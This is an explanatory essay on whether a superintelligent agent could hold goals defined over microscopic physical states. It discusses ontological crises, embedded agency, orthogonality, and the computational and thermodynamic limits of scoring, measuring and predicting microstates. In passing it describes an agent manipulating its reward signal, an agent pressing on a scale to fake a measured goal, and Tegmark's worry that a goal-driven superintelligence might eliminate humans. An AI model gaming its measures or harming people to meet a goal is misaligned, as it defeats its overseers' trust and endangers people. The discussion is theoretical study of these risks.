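# Could a superintelligence hold goals defined directly over fundamental physics?

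## What it means to have a goal about fundamental physics

A physics-level goal is about the complete microscopic state of the universe, or the history of such states, and only indirectly about everyday things such as chairs, people or money. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have asked whether a superintelligence (a mind that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field) could hold such a goal. The question is partly philosophical, because it depends on what it means to have a goal. It is also partly about physics and computer science, because any mind pursuing the goal has limited computing power and has to run on some of the same matter that the goal is about.

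The goal of making paperclips can be described at three levels. At the everyday level, the goal is to make paperclips, and anyone can check progress by counting them. At the level of chemistry, it is to arrange iron atoms into thin bent wires of a certain size and stiffness. A one-gram steel paperclip contains roughly 10²² atoms, so nobody could list the arrangement atom by atom, but a metallurgist could give a usable rule for recognising it. At the lowest level of established physics, the goal is to bring the quantum fields into one of a certain set of states. At this level, even an iron atom is a stable pattern in fields that extend through all of space, rather than a basic object. The set would have to include every field state that amounts to a world with many paperclips, and the obvious way to specify it is to start with the everyday concept of a paperclip and work out which field states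 correspond to it.

All three versions specify the same outcome, but checking whether it has occurred and finding actions that lead to it are very different tasks at each level.

### The basic terms

A microstate is a complete description of a physical system at the lowest level a theory recognises. For a gas in classical mechanics, the microstate lists the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a set of microstates that count as the same because they share chosen large-scale properties. For example, "air at 20 °C and normal pressure" is a macrostate, and an enormous number of microstates fit it. Coarse-graining replaces a microstate with its macrostate, which discards detail.

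A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A simple one for a paperclip maker returns the number of paperclips that exist on a chosen date. A goal is physics-level when its utility function takes microstates, or histories of them, as input. The paperclip count can take this form, but the function must then include a way to recognise paperclips in a microstate. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on rational preference, makes the same point about beauty and consciousness. If the world consists of quarks and an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to contain a detector for each, because its only input is quarks. A goal such as "maximise total energy" needs no such detector, since energy already appears in the physics.

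An ontology is the set of things and properties that exist according to an agent's world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent with a very small ontology. The agent believes that it stands in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. This change is an ontological refinement, the replacement of an ontology with a more accurate one whose basic terms may differ. The old goal carries over easily here because the five-location corridor also has a right-hand end.

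Other refinements leave the goal undefined. De Blanc also describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer has an input. An ontological crisis occurs when a goal from the old ontology has no defined meaning in the new one. The agent must then restate the old goal in the new terms, which is called rebinding, before it can plan.

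Some agents avoid the problem because their goals are not about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, tries to maximise the values that arrive on its reward channel, whatever produces them. Its possible input sequences stay the same however much its picture of the world changes, so its goal never needs translation. De Blanc still finds this unsatisfactory, because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, which the agent may learn to manipulate. A physics-level goal is an attempt to refer to the world itself instead of the signal.

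### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI is also unrealistic because it stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what this leaves out. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to change.

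An embedded agent, like Emmy, is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. Warehouse robots and people are both embedded agents. Demski and Garrabrant also say that such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings.

AIXI, by contrast, considers every computable environment, gives each n-bit program that could generate one a weight of 2^−n, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under this mixture. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it can compute things that nothing in the environments it considers can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines what happens when the world contains a second AIXI. The first agent's environment then includes something uncomputable and falls outside the class that AIXI considers, so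 theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead models the agent as an automaton that runs inside the environment's own dynamics. In this model, the environment always has more capacity than any agent within it.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent, which is smaller than the world it is part of, might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer their consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty, which is doubt about the consequences of one's own beliefs. The equations may fit on a page, while calculating the state of the world at noon tomorrow takes more computation than the agent can do. A goal about fundamental physics can therefore be short to write down but very hard to apply.

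Predicting the microstate of the universe would be difficult even if size were not a problem, because the microstate includes the agent's own memory and current computations. The prediction is therefore part of what the agent has to predict. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and deliberately build the road differently, so that no map can be accurate. Most predictions do not make themselves false in this way, but an agent that acts on its predictions cannot assume that they will leave the outcome unchanged.

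A utility function over microstates ranks outcomes, but it does not settle how the agent should compare actions. To compare two actions, the agent needs to know which microstates would follow from each, though it will take only one. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take action B. The probability of any result given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B, which in this case is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

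### Three senses of holding a goal

People use "has a goal" loosely, which does little harm for everyday goals. For physics-level goals, however, the phrase has at least three senses, and a system can have a goal in one sense but not in another. An example of a physics-level goal is to have as many iron atoms as possible in a certain crate, since the number of iron atoms there is a fact about the microstate.

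In the sense of evaluation, an agent holds a goal if it can compute the goal's value from a complete state. For the crate, this means going through the microstate and counting every atom with 26 protons. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses "reductive utility" for the view that rational preference always has this form. On this view, the possible worlds are the possible physical configurations of the universe, and the utility function U assigns a real number to each world ω. U must also be computable, meaning that some program, given ω and a permitted error ε, prints a number within ε of U(ω) and halts. The usual defence of computability is that an agent that cannot compute U has no evident way to use it. The essay argues against reductive utility, and one reason to doubt the view is that an embedded agent never has a complete ω to evaluate.

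In the sense of estimation, an agent holds a goal if it can refer to a quantity and estimate that quantity from evidence. Someone who wants iron atoms in the crate can put the crate on a scale. A kilogram of iron contains about 10²⁵ atoms, so the reading gives a good estimate of the count, and no step of the procedure represents any single atom. The essay's alternative to reductive utility, which it takes from the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, gives this practice a formal basis. Reductive utility begins with a value for every complete world and averages these values to get the value of an event. Jeffrey and Bolker assign values to events directly and require only that the values fit together. If an event E can come about in two exclusive ways, A and B, then

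V(E) = P(A | E) · V(A) + P(B | E) · V(B).

Suppose a delivery of wire has an 80% chance of being good steel, which would yield 1,000 paperclips, and a 20% chance of being poor steel, which would yield 200. The delivery is worth 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200 = 840 paperclips. The agent can calculate this without evaluating a universe, and on this approach no complete description of a universe has to exist.

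If a goal depends on an estimate, something has to make the agent's number an estimate of iron atoms rather than of the scale's reading. Otherwise the agent could satisfy the goal by pressing on the scale. A review that accompanies *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* similarly argues that the approach offers at best a hint of a solution until someone specifies the language in which the agent expresses events and how it revises their values as evidence comes in. The reviewer agrees that preferences apply more naturally to high-level concepts such as paperclips or human welfare than to quantum fields, but doubts that this requires giving up utility functions.

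In the descriptive sense, an agent holds a goal if an observer can describe its behaviour as maximising that goal. A magnet above the crate that pulls in iron filings meets this weak standard, though it contains no model of anything. The behaviour doesn't have to look purposeful either. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises the function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, crediting the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, that for any history of behaviour there is a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

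In the descriptive sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. This sense is almost empty when applied to physics, because even a stone maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual history of the universe's microstates and 0 to every other history. The description is informative only when it lets us predict something, for instance that the system would find another route to the same result if someone blocked the first.

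A superintelligence might therefore be able to hold a goal over fundamental physics in one sense but not in another. For the crate, evaluation is infeasible in practice, estimation needs a scale, and description needs only a magnet. Other goals fail in different senses, and showing that a goal is impossible in one sense does not necessarily show that it is impossible in another.

### The orthogonality thesis and its condition

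Much of the interest in strange goals comes from what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go together with nearly any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* calls the agent's ultimate objective. Bostrom's examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants only paperclips. The thesis is about logical possibility, so such agents could still be hard to build.

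Two of Bostrom's caveats bear directly on physics-level goals. First, complex motivations take up memory, so a very simple mind may have no room for them. Second, for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, they may need to be integrated with its decision processes, which also requires computing power. This second caveat rules out the purely descriptive sense of having a goal, since the stone has no decision processes.

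He adds that an agent has a reason to discard part of its utility function if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources relative to the chance that it will ever affect a decision. An agent whose utility function distinguished every microstate would have a strong reason to do this, because almost none of those distinctions would ever change what it did.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, for example, so some possible agent optimises for it. In the strong form, an intelligent agent also faces no difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond the computational difficulty of the goal itself. The agent does not have to be contorted in design, inefficient or unable to understand its own workings. To illustrate this,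 Yudkowsky imagines powerful aliens offering to pay people enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for a plan that yields many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two problems and could be at least as good at solving them.

The strong form thus includes a condition, and Yudkowsky's example of a goal that fails it is about fundamental physics. The goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 512 bits, and the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated output. Paying an agent would not help it pursue this goal. It would need to know the exact state of everything, including itself, and any action it took would change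 that state and so produce an unrelated hash.

Anyone who had the state could compute its hash, and many states may satisfy the hash goal, but no agent inside the universe could steer towards one. This differs from another of Yudkowsky's examples, making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no state of the world satisfies because the goal is self-contradictory.

In the sense of estimation, a superintelligence could want the hash to be zero and simply fail to achieve it, just as people often want things they have no idea how to get. But for practically any action, its best estimate of the probability that the hash comes out as zero on a given occasion is about 1 in 2⁵¹², so the goal gives it almost no basis for choosing between actions, and an observer could hardly tell it from an agent with no goal.

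The tractability condition therefore matters for physics-level goals in general. If the goal "maximise the universe's energy" resembles the paperclip goal, the orthogonality thesis covers it, and a superintelligence with that goal is as possible as any other. If it instead resembles the hash goal, the strong thesis doesn't cover it, and the weak thesis lacks the premise that supports it in the paperclip case.

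The formal evidence for orthogonality does not settle whether a bounded agent could have a goal about fundamental physics, because it relies on agents with unlimited computing power that are larger than their environments. Yudkowsky notes that one can write down formulas for such agents to optimise any goal. He sees no reason to expect that some goals would have workable bounded versions while others, such as paperclips, would not. That seems fair when comparing paperclips with happiness. For goals that take a complete microstate as input, the resources needed to obtain and process that input might be such a reason, depending on the goal.

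Yudkowsky also limits intractability to the difficulty of finding outward actions that achieve the goal. If an agent found it especially hard to keep wanting paperclips as it grew more intelligent, that difficulty would not count as intractability and would be evidence against orthogonality. Critics of the strong form of orthogonality think something like this does happen, because a mind that learns also changes the ontology in which its goals make sense.

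### Why physics looks like the natural place to state a goal

Paperclips, people and the agent itself all consist of whatever physics describes. At least on the physicalist picture behind reductive utility, the world's microstate determines every other fact about it, so a utility function over microstates can express any preference about how the world should be. Such a function also leaves no borderline cases, because it assigns a number to every microstate, including those containing half-bent wires or plastic imitations that may or may not count as paperclips. Everyday concepts can also turn out to rest on a mistake. Tegmark (2014) holds in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that goals stated in terms of physical quantities are the only currently programmable ones guaranteed to stay well-defined as an AI grows more intelligent.

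One of two rival answers is that physics-level goals are a stable endpoint. Each improvement to an agent's world model threatens the goals it stated in the older terms, and rebinding redefines them in terms of the next level down. The process stops at fundamental physics because there is no lower level. On this view, a sufficiently advanced mind would end up with goals over fundamental physics whether or not its builders intended it.

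The other answer is that such goals are an unreachable idealization. An embedded agent cannot store or compute complete microstates, so it relies on a multi-level world model, which describes the same thing at several levels of detail, and uses whichever level a task needs. Its goals stay at the level where it can work with them, and better physics changes only its account of what paperclips are made of. Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, and that this is why human values survive upheavals in physics.

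The two answers disagree on three points that can be examined separately. The first is whether a finite agent could know that it had reached the lowest level, since a goal over quantum fields is as vulnerable to the next theory as the goal over atoms was to quantum mechanics. The second is whether a refinement leaves a high-level goal undefined or only adds detail beneath it. The third is how much computation the goal requires. The senses of holding a goal matter most for this third point, because an agent that can never evaluate a physical quantity over the whole universe may still be able to estimate it well enough to act.

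## Scoring every possible arrangement of particles

The computation a physics-level goal requires depends on what the agent has to do with it. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in 2014 that assigning a value to every arrangement of particles in the universe might be a computational nightmare. This is hard to reconcile with his trust in goals stated in physical quantities, because such goals also assign a value to every arrangement.

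### Tegmark's argument

Most goals that people give to machines are well-defined because the task is narrow, such as winning a chess game under fixed rules. A final goal for a superintelligence, by contrast, covers the entire future of the universe. Tegmark says that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal of this kind would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But he notes that physics may contain no well-defined end of time, and that an arrangement the agent achieved earlier would typically not last.

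A less rigid version replaces the single target with a "goodness" function, a utility function over microstates. It gives every arrangement a value, and the agent aims for a high one. Tegmark objects that the function would need to assign values to more than a googolplex of arrangements (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He also objects that the values should agree with what people prefer, but the vast majority of arrangements contain no stars, planets or people. Humans have no experience of such worlds, so it is unclear who could judge how good they are.

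The last step is that goals can lose their meaning. For example, an AI told to get as many human souls as possible into heaven would have a meaningless goal if it discovered that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks this could happen to any goal based on our current understanding of the world. He thinks the only currently programmable goals that are guaranteed to keep their meaning refer to physical quantities alone, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He does not recommend these goals. He knows of no final goal that is both definable and desirable, and he expects that a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it more fully by eliminating us.

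But energy is also a function of the arrangement of particles, with a value for each of the googolplex arrangements. If their number made a goodness function impossible to program, it would make an energy function impossible too. So either the number of arrangements is not the real obstacle, or the physical goals that Tegmark calls programmable face it too.

### How many arrangements there are

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated the maximum number of operations that all the matter in the universe could have performed since the big bang. Under quantum mechanics, a system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Applied to all the matter inside the cosmic horizon over about 10¹⁰ years, this limit gives roughly 10¹²⁰ operations.

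His limit on memory comes from entropy, which measures how many microstates fit a given macrostate. A system with maximum entropy S can register S/(k ln 2) bits, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Gravity aside, the universe would reach its maximum entropy if all its matter turned into radiation, and could then register about 10⁹⁰ bits.

Since n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ states, 10⁹⁰ bits can distinguish 2^(10⁹⁰), or about 10^(3 × 10⁸⁹). A googolplex is 10^(10¹⁰⁰), and distinguishing that many states takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. Tegmark's figure is therefore too high by an enormous factor for ordinary matter and radiation.

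Gravity raises the count again, because black holes have far more entropy than the matter that forms them. According to *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025), the Sun's entropy is about 10⁵⁸ in units of k, and it would rise to about 10⁷⁷ if the same mass collapsed into a black hole. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, put the entropy of all supermassive black holes in the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k, which corresponds to more than a googolplex of states. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light emitted now will never reach us, has an entropy proportional to its area. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, calculate this entropy as 2.99 × 10¹²² k, or about 4 × 10¹²² bits.

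The horizon figure assumes that the dark energy driving the expansion of the universe stays constant forever. What the figure counts is also unsettled. Profumo and colleagues describe it as a measure of the quantum states accessible inside the horizon, whereas *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* describes the usual view, which attributes it to degrees of freedom beyond the horizon. Tegmark's "more than a googolplex" holds either way because of the black holes, although nobody knows how to describe a black hole's states as arrangements of particles. Even the smaller number is far too large for an agent to score the arrangements one at a time.

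### Storing the function

The most literal way to store a goodness function is a lookup table with one entry for each arrangement. Suppose each entry takes one bit, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Three hundred coins, each lying heads or tails, have 2³⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. By Lloyd's estimate, a table for them would use all the memory available in matter and radiation. Counting gravity raises his limit to about 10¹²⁰ bits, which a table for 400 coins would use up. No system can store such a table for its own states, because a system of n bits has 2ⁿ states, so the table would need 2ⁿ bits, which is always more than n.

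Compressing the table rarely helps, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to label the states of an n-bit system as good or bad, but fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits. Nearly all the labellings therefore have no description much shorter than the table itself. If a goal can be any function of the microstate, almost every goal is too large for any agent in the universe to store. Bostrom's caveat that a very simple mind may have no room for complex motivations applies here to minds of any size.

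### Measuring the state

Even an agent with a compact goal needs a state to apply it to. Four grams of helium, which is one mole, fill about 25 litres at room temperature and normal pressure. The chemistry pages of the University of Sheffield's *Helium* entry list the entropy of this amount as 126.153 joules per kelvin. The number of bits needed to specify the microstate is then

S / (k ln 2) = 126.153 / (1.381 × 10⁻²³ × 0.693) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵.

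That is about 22 bits per atom. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate of the memory of all the world's computers in 2001 was 10²¹ bits, so the description of the helium would have filled them 13,000 times over. The number of bits is finite only because quantum mechanics limits how finely states can differ. In classical mechanics, specifying the exact position of a single atom would take infinitely many digits.

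The record also has a cost in heat. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, is that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat into surroundings at temperature T. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, give this as about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. For the helium record, the factor k ln 2 cancels, and the minimum is the temperature times the entropy:

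298 K × 126 J/K ≈ 38 kJ.

This would warm a cup of water by about 36 °C. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say today's computers use about a billion times the minimum. At that rate, erasing the record once would take more than ten hours of a one-gigawatt power station's output.

The 38 kJ is the energy needed to clear the memory for reuse, and an agent can sometimes avoid using it. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, points out that copying data into blank memory is reversible and so has no minimum energy requirement. Clearing one of two copies is also reversible if they are known to be identical. A computation that keeps its input can avoid the requirement as well. But each helium atom collides with others several billion times a second, so the record soon stops matching the gas. The agent can then keep the old record and use more memory,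 erase it and release heat, or predict how the gas has changed.

Physicists still disagree about whether the entropy increase comes from measurement or erasure. *Notes on Landauer's Principle* attributes it to erasure, while *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025), about an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules, attributes it to measurement. An agent that keeps measuring and erasing goes through both steps in every cycle, so the dispute matters less for the agent than for the theory.

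For the universe as a whole, an agent would run out of memory before heat became a problem. Profumo and colleagues calculate that the photons of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, have an entropy of 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ k. Recording their microstate would take about 7.5 × 10⁸⁹ bits, which is close to Lloyd's limit on the information that all matter and radiation could store. The agent would still have to record everything else, and it has the separate problem that it cannot model itself completely.

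### Predicting the next state

Prediction takes less computation than one might expect from the number of possible states, because the agent has to follow only the state that occurs. Lloyd notes that a quantum computer can simulate any system with local interactions using only as many degrees of freedom as the system has. The number of operations grows in proportion to the time simulated. The corresponding methods on an ordinary computer generally need memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles.

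Even with proportional growth, the number of operations can be very large from the start. By Lloyd's reasoning, a simulation needs at least about E/ħ operations per second of simulated time. The thermal energy of the helium is about 3.7 kJ, so simulating one second of it takes roughly 3.5 × 10³⁷ operations. Lloyd generously estimated that all the world's computers performed 10³¹ operations over two years.

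Lloyd interprets his figures of 10¹²⁰ operations and 10⁹⁰ bits in three ways. They are the most the universe could have computed, the amount it has computed so far if the universe itself counts as a computer, and the least a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe's history. A perfect simulation would therefore need a computer as large as the universe and would run no faster than the universe does, so the agent could not learn the result of an action sooner than by waiting for it. Comparing two actions would take two such simulations. Lloyd leaves open how much extra work it would take to simulate the known particles in full, and how hard it would be to simulate quantum gravity.

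### Searching for the best action

Suppose a plan consists of 400 yes-or-no choices. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ such plans, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so an agent that used one operation on each would exceed Lloyd's limit for the history of the universe. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of that many steps, so it would reach the limit at around 800 choices.

Goals about everyday objects also involve too many combinations to score one by one. The manager of a paperclip factory probably makes more than 800 choices a year and never compares all the combinations. She can improve the wire supply without reconsidering the packaging, because the number of paperclips depends on both in a fairly simple way. Search is hopeless when a goal has no such structure, as with Yudkowsky's hash goal.

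### Short formulas

The strongest reply to Tegmark's googolplex begins with the fact that the goals people would think of stating don't need a table of scores for every arrangement. The total kinetic energy of a gas is the sum of ½mv² over its atoms. That formula fits on one line and gives a value to every arrangement, including those that will never occur. Chess programs likewise use rules to evaluate positions instead of storing a list of every possible one.

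This largely removes the tension in Tegmark's argument. A function can have a googolplex of inputs and still be easy to program. The goodness function is hard to program because nobody knows a formula that leads from particles to goodness. Tegmark's second objection, about worlds outside human experience, comes closer to this difficulty than his first. A designer could handle the lifeless worlds in one line by giving them all a value of zero, but that would be a value judgment, and the designer would still have to say what makes one world with people in it better than another. Defining energy or particle number requires no such choices, although physics may not define them as cleanly as Tegmark assumes.

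However, a short formula removes only the first of the four difficulties. The agent would still need the speed of every atom to calculate the helium's exact kinetic energy.

### Sums of local terms

For many goals, an agent can do without the exact value. Divide space into N cells and suppose that the goal is a sum U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N, where each term depends only on what is in its own cell. The number of iron atoms in the universe has this form. For any action a, the expected total is then the sum of the local expectations:

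E[U | a] = E[u₁ | a] + E[u₂ | a] + … + E[u_N | a].

This holds however strongly the contents of the cells depend on one another. Take two boxes, each of which holds an atom with probability ½. The expected number of atoms is 1 if the boxes are independent. It is also 1 if the boxes are always both full or both empty, and if there is always exactly one full box. Now suppose the goal is to have both boxes full, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected value is ¼ in the first case, ½ in the second and 0 in the third. To pursue this goal, the agent has to know how the contents of the boxes are related, which doesn't affect the expected number of atoms.

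An agent with an additive goal therefore never has to evaluate a complete state. For the helium, a thermometer reading gives an average kinetic energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per atom, and multiplying by the number of atoms gives a total of 3.7 kJ. If the temperature is known exactly, the actual total typically differs from this by about one part in a trillion, so the full record of 10²⁵ bits could improve the estimate by no more than that.

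To choose between actions a and b, the agent may not need to calculate either expected total. It needs only the difference between them, so it can ignore every cell with the same expected value under both actions. Moving a hand disturbs the microstate of everything the movement can ever affect, but if the agent cannot predict whether a disturbance will raise or lower a distant cell's value, that cell's expected value stays practically the same. Search is also easier when choices affect separate cells. If 400 two-option choices each affect a different cell, the agent can settle each choice on its own, which takes 800 evaluations instead of 2⁴⁰⁰.

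Additivity simplifies prediction less than it simplifies the agent's other tasks. A cell's contents tomorrow depend on what flows in from its neighbours, so the agent still needs a model of how the cells interact. But the model only has to get averages right, which is easy for a gas near equilibrium and much harder for a planet's weather next year. If the model is poor, the agent will estimate future scores poorly, but it can still use the goal, just as people can plan ahead with imperfect predictions.

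This reply applies only to estimating a goal; exact evaluation remains as infeasible as before. It covers the amount of a chosen substance, the number of particles of a given kind, and energy wherever interactions are short-range. Quantities that depend on pairs of distant objects, such as gravitational energy, are only slightly harder to estimate, since the agent can treat a faraway star as a single point. For a goal such as "at least a thousand iron atoms", the agent also needs some idea of how far the total might stray from its average, which depends on how the cells vary together. This still requires much less information than a complete state.

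Tegmark lists several quantities that look rigorously definable, and the reply helps with some more than others. One is the fraction of all matter that has the form of a particular organism, such as the bacterium *E. coli*. If the total amount of matter hardly changes, this fraction is practically a sum over small regions, but its formula has to include a detector for *E. coli* and is therefore longer than the formula for energy. The computing capacity of the universe is also roughly additive, because on Lloyd's account the maximum number of operations per second depends on a system's total energy and not on how that energy is divided among its parts.

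Another item on the list is the amount of consciousness, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with integrated information. This is meant to measure the information a system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately, so it cannot be a sum over those parts. Calculating it involves comparing ways of cutting the system in two, and a system of 300 elements can be cut in about 10⁹⁰ ways. An agent could add up the figures for separate brains, but it would have to get each brain's figure by some method other than summing over its parts.

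### Goals that depend on the whole state

A goal can have a very short formula and still be out of reach. Suppose that a container holds 10,000 atoms and the goal is for the number in its upper half to be even. An instrument reports which half each atom is in and is right 99.9% of the time. It misplaces about ten atoms, and because some of the errors cancel, the count is typically off by about three. For an agent that wants as many atoms as possible in the upper half, this is an excellent measurement. For the agent that wants an even number it is worthless, since the probability that the reading has the right parity is

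½ + ½ × (0.998)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ ½ + 10⁻⁹.

An agent with an additive goal can estimate the value of a state from incomplete knowledge, because each cell contributes a small share of the total and a mistake about one cell changes the estimate by only that share. With a parity goal, a mistake about a single atom reverses the answer. The agent therefore needs to know the complete state, and knowing nearly all of it is hardly more useful than knowing none of it.

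Some goals that depend on all the cells together are easier to pursue. If the goal is a crystal with no defects in any cell, a single defective cell means failure, and the exact probability of success depends on how defects occur together. The agent can still make progress, because each defect it removes brings the crystal closer to success. By contrast, removing one atom from the upper half of the container changes whether the number of atoms there is odd or even, but the agent does not know which it was before or which it is now.

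An agent with enough control could avoid the problem by pushing all 10,000 atoms into the lower half, leaving zero in the upper half, which is an even number. For a parity goal about the whole universe, it would need the same control everywhere, because a single atom equally likely to be on either side would make odd and even equally likely again.

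## A goal inside a simulated universe whose laws are fully known

In the real universe, an agent might fail at a physics-level goal because nobody knows the fundamental laws. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970, avoids this problem because its laws are fully known. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in discrete steps according to one local rule. A live cell stays alive at the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours are alive, and otherwise stays dead.

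Those two sentences state the complete physics of this world, and its microstate is the list of live cells. Hobbyists and researchers have built logic gates and working computers out of patterns of cells, so an agent could in principle be such a pattern too. Its memory would be made of the same kind of cells as its surroundings.

### Maximising live cells

Suppose the agent wants as many live cells as possible at some future step T. This physics-level goal has a very short formula, which counts 1 for each live cell and 0 for each dead one. Because each term depends on only one cell, the agent can estimate the total by adding up the cells' expected values.

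The agent can also ignore most of a large grid. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its neighbours, so effects spread by at most one cell per step. After 100 steps, changing a single cell can have affected at most a square of 201 × 201 cells. In a grid of a million by a million, almost every cell is out of the agent's reach for a long time.

The same speed limit makes exact prediction harder. A cell's state at step 100 can depend on any of the 40,401 cells around it at step 0, and information from the outermost cells takes 100 steps to reach the centre. So an agent in the middle of unknown surroundings can't collect everything it needs before step 100, even if it knows the laws perfectly and however fast it computes.

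The agent may do better by building something predictable. A 2 × 2 square of live cells, known as a block, never changes if nothing hits it, because each of its cells has three live neighbours. Blocks spaced one cell apart don't disturb each other, and they fill four of every nine cells. If the agent could clear an area of 999 × 999 cells and fill it this way, the area would hold 110,889 blocks, or 443,556 live cells. The agent would know this part of its score without inspecting any cells. It would plan in terms of blocks even though its goal would still be about cells.

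### Too few states to represent the world

An agent of n cells has 2ⁿ states, while a world of N cells has 2ᴺ. An agent smaller than its world therefore has too few states to represent each state of the world with a different one. A 4 × 4 world has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 states and a 2 × 2 agent inside it has 16, so each agent state would have to represent 4,096 world states on average. Even an agent that filled 15 of the 16 cells would have only half as many states as the world.

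An agent can still know the complete state in some cases. In the 4 × 4 world, an agent of nine cells could use seven of them to copy the seven cells outside it. If its two spare cells are always dead, its own state then determines the state of the whole world, itself included. But this works only in the 128 world states where the copy is accurate and the spare cells are dead, and it requires the agent to be larger than the rest of the world.

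The counting argument also applies only to states, not to scores. The 4 × 4 world has 65,536 microstates but only 17 possible scores, from 0 to 16 live cells, and five cells of memory can represent them all. The live-cell goal ranks all 12,870 microstates with exactly eight live cells equally. Its utility function takes a microstate as input, but each value corresponds to a macrostate. An agent could scan the grid one cell at a time and keep only a running total, although the cells it had already counted would change before it finished.

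### Measuring and predicting oneself

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance. It holds in the Game of Life because two states of the grid can agree on all the agent's cells and differ elsewhere. The agent's records are all in its own cells, so they are the same in both states, and the agent cannot use them to determine which state the grid is in.

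A related limit applies to questions about the past and future. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) describes an inference device by its setup and its yes-or-no conclusion, both of which are facts about the universe that contains it. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion about whether the quantity has that value in every history compatible with that setup. The definition covers instruments and memories as well as predictors.

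Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer. Suppose an agent in the Game of Life is asked whether a certain cell will be dead at step 1,000, and it answers "yes" by making that cell live at that step and "no" by leaving it dead. Either answer is wrong, however much computing power the agent has. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum randomness, so Wolpert concludes that Laplace was, in a limited sense, wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow perfect prediction in a deterministic universe.

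Two agents cannot both be perfect predictors of each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has one purple and one yellow particle at each position, each with its spin up or down. The purple device's setup fixes the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin. The yellow device's setup fixes the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. To infer the yellow conclusion, the purple device needs one row where the two spins always match and another where they always differ. To infer the purple conclusion, the yellow device needs a column of each kind. But the row of matching spins crosses the column of differing spins, so the two spins at that position would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

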